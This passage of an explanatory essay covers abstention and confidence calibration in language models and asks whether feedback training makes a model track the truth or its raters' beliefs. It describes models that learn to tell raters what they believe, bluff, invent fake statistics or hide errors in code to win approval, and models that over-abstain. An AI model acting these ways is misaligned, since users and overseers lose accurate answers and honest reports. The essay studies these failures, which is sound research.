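| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

These results fit the idea of a critical value. Before training, Granite was right on 46.8% of the questions when it had to answer them all. It mostly abstained once the threshold rose above that, to 50%. Qwen had started at 67.5%, above every threshold in the table, and it never collapsed. As the score for abstaining rose from its lowest to its highest value, Qwen gave about 13 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's jump from 7% to 78% is far too large to be chance.

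On harder maths problems with open answers, Granite instead abstained too rarely. It almost never said "I don't know" before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and the model still declined none of the problems afterwards. Jha and colleagues then taught it the phrase with supervised examples before reinforcement learning. When they used "I don't know" as the target for every question it had got wrong, about 60% of its responses became abstentions, and reinforcement learning did not fix this. Using the phrase as the target for a random 30% of the questions worked better, although random labels don't teach a model what it knows.

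*TIAR* (May 2026) proposes penalising needless abstention directly, with a reward that depends on how many attempts at the question succeed. Abstaining scores 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. Zhang and colleagues doubt that such adjustments can fully prevent collapse, since they don't restore the training signal once the model has stopped answering.

### Keeping the threshold out of training

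A small change in the reward had a large effect on Granite but very little in other experiments. Zhang and colleagues retrained three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with TruthRL, using scores of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining, and tested each on three sets of factual questions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three scores. When Wei and colleagues varied the same scores, coverage fell from about 85% to 66%, but their model had documents to consult. Adjusting the reward is evidently an unreliable way to control how often a model answers.

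To find out what abstention training achieves, Zhang and colleagues split the risk into parts:

risk = r₀/c − G − ((1 − c)/c) × D

Here r₀ is the error rate of the original model when it answers everything, and c is coverage. G is the net number of answers that training corrected, as a share of the questions answered. D is the share of abstentions that were justified, meaning that the original model would have been wrong. In the example at the start of the section, r₀ is 0.2, c is 0.78, G is zero and D is 140/220, which again gives a risk of 7.7%.

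Researchers compared TruthRL with a filter on the original model that withheld answers when repeated attempts disagreed in meaning. At the same coverage, an average of 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions and 84.6% of the filter's were justified, so about one abstention in six was needless under each method. TruthRL still had a lower risk, but only because the training had also made the model's answers more accurate.

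Their own method, TAPS, therefore trains a model only to answer correctly, then uses a separate confidence estimate to decide which answers to show. With a probe as the estimator, TAPS had an average risk 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage, and a lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons. On average, it did better on only one model, Qwen3-8B, and very slightly worse on the other two. The more important difference is that an operator can change TAPS's confidence threshold without retraining the model.

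The method's first stage scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer, so without the filter the model habitually guesses. The probe also needs answers that somebody has checked, and the researchers had to refit it after the accuracy training, which often weakened the model's own confidence signals.

Che and colleagues' theory led them to a similar design. During training, the model must answer every question, and a reward much like RLCR's teaches it to estimate its confidence. Only when people use the model does it abstain if its confidence falls below a threshold. On the kind of easy questions where the penalty had made the small model abstain, this design raised coverage from 47% to about 80%.

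### How current models trade accuracy against error

The company Artificial Analysis tests commercial models on this trade-off. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The net score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise it, wrong ones lower it, and abstentions leave it unchanged. A model that scores 0 gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

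The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which has an unusual definition:

hallucination rate = wrong/(wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get right, whereas risk is the share of wrong answers among the questions it answered. A model that answered 99 questions correctly and one incorrectly would have a risk of 1% and a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that always abstained would have a hallucination rate of 0%. In one edition of the results, Artificial Analysis listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%.

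In the latest edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the most accurate model does not have the best net score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at its highest effort setting, was right on 68% of the questions and had a net score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description suggests, we can work out the rest:

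| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Risk | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | about 7% | 11% |

Risk here counts only answers that were fully right or wrong. The Claude model scores higher than the Gemini model only if the penalty for an error is less than about half the credit for a right answer. At a penalty of 9, the Gemini model would score about 17 and the Claude model −130.

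Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but was not among the top three on net score. It therefore answered at most about half of the questions correctly, and must have declined or only partly answered most of the others. The benchmark can't measure how many of those it would have got right, so a low hallucination rate may hide a lot of over-abstention.

Net scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. Anthropic's models led then because of their low hallucination rates, while xAI's Grok 4 was the most accurate. The current version omits questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the old one, so the rise to 54 probably understates the progress.

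Developers also compete on combined rankings, where the weight given to abstention matters. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis's overall index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. If the second part is one minus the hallucination rate, a model that declined every question would earn 5 of those 15 points, the same as a model that answered every question and got half of them right. This gives abstention more credit than ranking by accuracy alone, but Artificial Analysis chose how to weigh errors against abstentions, and its choice may not suit a particular user.

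### Who should set the threshold?

A model should need more confidence to answer when a wrong answer would do more harm. If a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong film date loses 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. A wrong drug dose might kill a patient, and if it does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold rises to 99%.

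The threshold also depends on what happens after the model abstains. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) treats the reward for abstaining as the value of the fallback, which may be a plain refusal or a referral to someone else. If a pharmacist can supply the dose a minute later, abstaining may be worth 0.9, and the threshold from the earlier formula rises to 99.9%. If nobody else is available and the patient goes without treatment, abstaining is also unsafe. It may then be worth −20, which lowers the threshold to 79%.

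A hospital can estimate these values for its own staff much better than a model developer can. The developer doesn't know whether a pharmacist is on duty, and has other concerns, such as leaderboards and raters who may dislike hedged answers. This is a good reason to keep the threshold outside the model, where the hospital can set it. If training has fixed how often the model answers, the hospital has to accept a compromise the developer made for all users.

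General chatbots are harder, because the same person may ask about a film and then a drug dose, and will rarely say how serious an error would be. In practice, the developer chooses a default. OpenAI says in its Model Spec, a set of rules for how its models should behave, that expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold. A developer could set stricter defaults for medicine and law, but would have to recognise those questions reliably, and someone may ask about a drug dose for a crime novel as well as for a patient.

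Whoever chooses the threshold also has to check how often the answers that pass it are right. In Terven and colleagues' tests, a threshold of 85% let through answers that were right only 66% of the time on a new set of questions. To confirm an error rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, a hospital would have to check about 1,500 answers about drug doses, which would take roughly 127 hours at five minutes each. It may find that the model makes some errors with full confidence, so that no threshold, however strict, brings the error rate down to 1%. In that case, the hospital shouldn't use the model for doses.

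## Does the model learn to track the truth or what its raters believe?

Stating an honest probability earns a model the most reward only if each answer is graded on whether it is true. When people do the grading, the grade depends on whether they accepted the answer. Schulman raised this problem in his 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, feedback training relied only on human approval, which he described as "what's convincing, what sounds right".

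If the confidence reward described earlier, y − (p − y)², sets y to 1 whenever a rater approves, instead of whenever the answer is right, the best confidence p to state is the probability of approval. Likewise, under the penalty scheme, the model does best by answering whenever that probability is above the threshold. Even completely successful training can therefore produce a model whose confidence matches its chance of approval instead of its chance of being right. How much harm this does depends on the kind of mistakes raters make.

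### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Suppose raters mark 10% of answers incorrectly, at random, and a model is 95% sure of an answer. The rater approves if the answer is right and the mark is correct (0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855), or if the answer is wrong and the mark is incorrect (0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005). The total is 86%, so the model earns the most by stating 86%. For any true probability q, the best-paid confidence is

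a = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

A model that is certain of its answer states 90%, and one that is certain its answer is wrong states 10%. The errors narrow the range of stated probabilities but keep the answers in the same order. If the company rechecks a sample of marks and finds the 10% error rate, a program can convert a stated probability a into the true probability with the formula (a − 0.1)/0.8. The company can also have three raters mark each answer independently and go by the majority, which cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%.

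Raters in a hurry probably miss errors more often than they reject correct answers. Suppose they approve 40% of wrong answers and reject 5% of right ones. If an answer has probability q of being right, its chance of approval is 0.4 + 0.55q. When a rejected answer loses 1 point, the trainer intends the model to answer only if q is above 50%, but the model earns more by answering whenever q is above 18%. Lenient raters therefore teach a model to guess, even if their errors are random among the right answers and among the wrong ones.

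False beliefs that raters share do more damage. Suppose a model knows the correct answers to 1,000 questions, but all the raters believe the same falsehood about 50 of them. If an approved answer earns 1 point and a rejected one earns nothing, an honest model scores 950, while a model that predicts what the raters believe scores 1,000. Under the confidence reward, the honest model scores only 900, because it loses a point each time it states 100% confidence in an answer the raters reject.

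Adding raters doesn't help, because they all make the same mistake. A program can't correct the stated confidences afterwards either, since the rater-predicting model assigns 100% to both the 50 false answers and the 950 true ones. Unlike a model that has picked up a misconception from its training text, this one has the right answer and is rewarded for giving the wrong one.

Real raters make some systematic mistakes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that inconsistency between people's judgements in two feedback datasets leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This figure doesn't measure how often raters share a false belief about a fact, because judgements about harm may vary more than judgements about dates.

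A model trained on the 50 questions could memorise 50 false answers, which would limit the damage to those questions. It could instead learn a general habit of saying what people believe, and apply it to questions nobody rated. Honesty training depends on habits carrying over to new questions, so this habit might carry over too.

### A reporter that predicts its audience

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives the general form of the objection. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People look at the predicted video and choose the actions that seem to keep the diamond safe.

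Some actions would produce a reassuring video even as a thief steals the diamond, for example because he has tampered with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering internally. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, an extra output trained to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" But people can give reliable training answers only for situations they fully understand.

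Two very different reporters would give perfect answers in training:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

If the tampering is good enough to fool people, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". But the two agree wherever people judge correctly, so they have the same training loss on those examples. If people make even one predictable mistake in the training data, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies the mistake.

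In the example of the 1,000 questions, the honest model corresponds to the direct translator and the rater-predicting model corresponds to the human simulator. The 950 questions on which raters are right don't distinguish the two models.

Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any proposal for which they can describe a plausible failure. They show that good answers during training don't guarantee an honest reporter. They don't show how likely a dishonest one is, and they write that it isn't obvious whether training would find an honest reporter or a dishonest one.

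### Which is easier to learn?

If two rules fit the training data equally well, training may favour the one that is simpler or takes less computation. At first this seems to favour honesty, because the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason and has to run it for each question, while the direct translator only has to look up what the predictor has already computed.

Christiano and colleagues answer that how hard translation is depends on how much the predictor's representation of the world differs from ours. A predictor that represents only atoms would need a complicated rule to say where the diamond is. That rule may grow with the predictor, while a model of human reasoning stays the same size. They find limiting the reporter's computation more promising, because the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work. But if the training questions are easy for people, simulating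 people may also take little computation.

Another proposal is to penalise a reporter that waits until the predictor has computed the video, since the diamond's fate should be settled earlier. This fails if the thief disables the camera first and steals the diamond later. The reporter can then determine that people will see nothing wrong earlier than it can determine whether the theft will happen. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories a person would find believable.

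The balance is different for questions about facts, because a language model has little translating to do. The word "birthday", for example, means the same to the model's users as it does in its training text. The features for known and unknown names that Ferrando and colleagues found also suggest that the model has a usable signal before anyone trains it to abstain. But pretraining has taught the model to predict what people write, so it already contains much of what it needs to simulate them. Training doesn't have to build either policy from scratch, so simplicity doesn't clearly favour tracking the truth or simulating the raters.

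Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, go further and deny that language models can do the introspection that honest uncertainty requires. In their view, "I'm not sure" reflects only which words are likely in the context. This claim is too strong, because changing an internal feature can change whether a model declines to answer. But it fairly describes a model that has learnt when people expect to hear the phrase.

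Imperfect rewards may also be less dangerous than the scores suggest. *Article review discovering latent knowledge Burns Ye et al*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that a flawed reward doesn't automatically select a policy that exploits the flaw. Rewards strengthen whatever computations produced the rewarded answer. If a model begins by answering from its own knowledge, 950 correct marks out of 1,000 will mostly strengthen that habit, and a habit that would score higher won't be strengthened if the model never tries it.

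This is a good reason not to treat the human simulator as inevitable. The reason is weaker for popular misconceptions, because they are common on the web. A model is therefore likely to produce them in some of its attempts, and raters will reward those attempts.

### What raters reward

Studies have found that raters tend to miss errors in assertive text and mark down expressions of doubt. In Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, one group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, while another group marked specific errors in them. Refusing to answer a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other error, and much more than factual errors did.

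The researchers then instructed models to write in either an authoritative or an uncertain manner, hid the instructions from the crowdworkers, and carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. Crowdworkers also judged that uncertain answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found that they contained fewer, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, but this doesn't show that assertiveness caused the high ratings, since good answers may also sound more assertive.

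In four datasets used to train reward models, raters tended to prefer plain statements to expressions of either doubt or emphatic certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched the datasets for expressions such as "perhaps" and "I'm certain". Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%.

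These differences are small, and Zhou and colleagues didn't control for accuracy. If writers express doubt mainly when they are wrong, raters have good reason to reject more of those texts. A reward model trained on such data showed a much stronger preference. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain replies an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86.

In practice, even a plain statement conveys certainty. In a trivia game run by Zhou and colleagues, people saw how an AI agent began its answer and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, and on doubtful openings about 10% of the time. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to a hedged one that is accurate. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a model can win that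 preference just by leaving out its doubts.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a high confidence score attached and one with a low score. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether people had originally chosen that answer or rejected it. This bias would therefore reward a language model for stating high confidence even if raters judged the answers themselves perfectly.

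Leng and colleagues also tried to remove the bias without collecting any ground truth. One of their methods deletes the stated confidence, has the reward model score the bare answer, and then adjusts that score:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score for the bare answer, r̄ is a running average of past scores, and s is the stated confidence. If an answer scores 1 point above average, stating 90% adds 0.8 and stating 10% subtracts 0.8. For an answer 1 point below average, the signs reverse.

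The method reduced calibration error on six sets of test questions while keeping accuracy about the same. But the adjustment is linear in s, so it is not a proper scoring rule. A model gets the most reward by stating 100% when it expects an above-average score and 0% when it expects a below-average one. More importantly for this objection, the adjustment rewards confidence in answers that the reward model scores highly. This removes the general bias toward certainty but does not correct any shared false belief.

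### More convincing without being more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether feedback training makes models misleading. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and people had 3 minutes to judge the answer. In a programming task, the model wrote a program, and people had 10 minutes to judge it. The researchers then compared people's verdicts with the correct ones.

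Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but it made people approve their work more often. The table gives the rise in approval in percentage points and the share of wrong outputs that people approved.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
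| Reading, reward model made for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the reading task, the trained models invented more persuasive evidence, such as fake statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In programming, they wrote harder-to-read code that contained errors but passed the tests people thought of.

A later critique casts doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary feedback training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the original study's code. In the reading task, the reward model did not receive the story. The model in training received only the beginning, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. In those cases, neither model had the information to identify the right answer,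 so training could improve only the argument for an answer.

The critics reran one version of the reading task with a newer model, Llama 3.1. They let it reason before answering and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they removed the story again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the study with human judges or rerun the other two versions. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

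*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that withholding the story is realistic, because people with little time can't check a long text either. They also say that popular training software commonly cuts texts short.

Raters often haven't read the source, but a company that also hides it from the model has made an avoidable mistake. It matters more for honesty training that the model in the original experiment usually couldn't have known the answer. An honest reply would have been "I can't tell from this passage", but the training didn't reward that reply. The experiment shows that a model can learn to bluff more persuasively, but not that it will abandon an answer it knows is right because its raters believe something else.

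### Marking against an answer key

The most direct response is to take raters' opinions out of the reward by marking answers against known facts, as Damani, Wei, Wu and their colleagues did. Then y records whether an answer is true rather than whether a rater approves of it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) provides more evidence that this works where answers are easy to check. In its experiments, small models trained on mathematics problems became overconfident when the reward depended only on correctness. Rewards based on the Brier score produced well-calibrated models, except for one combination of model and dataset in which many answers had an invalid format.

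Wen and colleagues also trained models on the same tasks with the same method, but rewarded them directly for being correct. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often than the models trained on a substitute for human judgement.

Grading against an answer key keeps raters' preference for confident language out of the reward, along with their false beliefs wherever the key is right. The key can still contain errors that many people share, and the confidence reward then encourages the model to be certain of them, as a mistaken rater would. A company can reduce this risk by building the key from primary records instead of encyclopedias, but each fact then takes more than five minutes.

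### Better-informed raters

Where no answer key exists, the company can hire experts or give raters better tools. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, recommends fact-checking, expert labels and retrieval of sources when raters prefer fluent wrong answers. Hosking and colleagues' careful checks caught errors that crowdworkers missed, and access to the full story made a large difference in the rerun of the reading task. These remedies should work well against the many rater errors that come from haste or missing information.

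Expert raters help less with false beliefs that experts share. If experts hold 10 false beliefs about the 1,000 questions where ordinary raters held 50, a model gains 10 points, rather than 50, by predicting its raters' beliefs instead of the truth. This weakens the incentive to match the raters, but the remaining errors are harder to find because nobody on the company's staff can recognise them.

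AI raters can process more text than people can, and Schulman thought they were becoming necessary because human labellers could no longer keep up. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an estimate that ranking answers with a language model also costs a tenth as much as paying people to do it. But they warn that reducing human input leaves fewer chances to catch factual errors. An AI rater trained on much the same web pages as the model it rates will probably make many of the same factual errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

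Christiano and colleagues examine how much it would help to have better raters in the vault example. They first suggest having a person plan the tampering and then label the result. If the camera software has a hundred weaknesses, someone watching the video may think of three and miss the one the planner used. The planner would label the result correctly and the watcher would not, so a reporter that simulates the watcher would lose reward.

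A reporter could simulate a more thorough person, one who considers all hundred weaknesses, and lose nothing. It would still miss tampering that relies on physics no person understands. Christiano and colleagues next imagine AI assistants that help people learn that physics, but argue that a large network may acquire knowledge through training much more easily than assistants can explain it to us, so we would still lack some of what it knows.

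This last step matters little for a stranger's birthday, which anyone can understand and confirm with the right document, but it matters more for scientific predictions. Schulman noted that correct statements about the future can be unconvincing at first, and he thought approval-based rewards could make it hard for models to produce new knowledge.

### Paying separately for a confession

A trainer could reward a confession separately from the answer. After answering, the model writes a second message about whether it was guessing or said something it doesn't believe. A separate grader scores this message for accuracy, and nothing in it can reduce the reward for the answer.

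Suppose a model invents a plausible birthday and a rater approves it, earning the model 1 point. If the model lost that point by admitting the guess, it would score higher by hiding it. If an accurate confession instead earns a separate point, the model gets 2 points for admitting the guess and 1 for hiding it. The model may still guess in its answer, but it no longer scores higher by hiding the guess, and a program can use the confession to warn the user.

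The grader has to know whether the model's confession is accurate. When the model confesses to guessing, the grader can often check this without knowing the correct answer, by asking the same question several times and seeing whether the model's answers agree. This tests the model's own behaviour, so it doesn't depend on what the rater believes.

On the 50 questions where raters share a false belief, repeated questioning doesn't help, because a model that predicts what its raters believe gives their answer every time. If it then confesses that it believes something else, a grader who shares the false belief judges the answer correct and the confession inaccurate, and withholds the point. The model therefore earns more reward by confirming the falsehood. Separating the rewards thus makes bluffing easier to catch, but a grader who shares the error has just as much influence as before.

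### Questions on which raters are known to be wrong

Researchers can test whether a model has learned to predict its raters' beliefs by asking it questions that most raters get wrong but reliable records can settle. They first have to confirm that the model answered these questions correctly before feedback training, because otherwise it might never have learned the answers. Suppose it consistently answered 100 such questions correctly before the training, and afterwards gives the raters' wrong answer to 60 of them. The training has then taught it to give its raters' answers even to questions it could already answer correctly.

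Researchers could also add such questions to the training set with correct labels. If the answer key is correct on the 50 disputed questions, the honest model scores 1,000 and the model that predicts ordinary raters scores 950. A small number of well-chosen questions can reverse the incentive because the two models give different answers only on these questions.

This test only works if somebody knows where the raters are wrong. A model could pass by learning to give the experts' answer on well-known myths and the popular answer on everything else. TruthfulQA has this problem because its questions concern misconceptions that people have already identified and corrected. By Christiano and colleagues' argument, a model that simulates the people who wrote the test would also get every question right, so the test can expose a model that copies ordinary raters but can't distinguish one that copies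 the test writers from one that tracks the truth.

### Facts beyond the reach of any label

A company might train a model only on questions with certain answers, such as arithmetic and well-documented facts, and hope that it also states its uncertainty accurately on other questions. The model could learn to state either the probability that its answer is true or the probability that a careful checker would accept it. With a perfect answer key, the two probabilities are the same for every training question, so training doesn't distinguish between them. The table gives invented probabilities for three questions outside the training set.

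| Question | Chance that the model's answer is true | Chance that a careful checker accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| A birthday recorded in one obituary | 95% | 95% |
| The year of a battle that every reference book gets wrong | 90% | 5% |
| The reason for a dead politician's unexplained resignation | 10% | 70% |

For the birthday, it makes no difference which number the model has learnt to state, because a checker who finds the obituary will accept the true date. The same is true of many facts behind the coverage problem, which nobody has checked but a checker would get right. If the trainers used a sound answer key, the objection in this section matters little for these facts.

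The model may have worked out the correct year of the battle from letters written at the time, while a checker would consult reference books that give a different year. A model that has learnt to predict acceptance will give the books' year with high confidence. No record settles the reason for the resignation, so a checker can judge only whether an explanation sounds plausible. The same model will state 70% confidence in a plausible explanation even if it has little reason to believe it.

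Adding ten thousand more questions about birthdays to the training set wouldn't show whether the model has learnt to track the truth or what its raters believe. Random checks worked for measuring error rates, but they wouldn't show this either, because nobody can mark the answers about the resignation, and checkers would mark the battle incorrectly. The model's behaviour on such questions depends on which rule training happened to favour.

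Questions whose answers become known later can help show whether a model tracks the truth or its raters' beliefs. A company can record a model's confidence about the result of a drug trial before the trial ends, along with experts' opinions at the time. If the model does well on trials whose results surprised the experts, it can't just have been repeating their views. This test takes years for some questions, and it can't be used for the politician's reasons if he never wrote them down.
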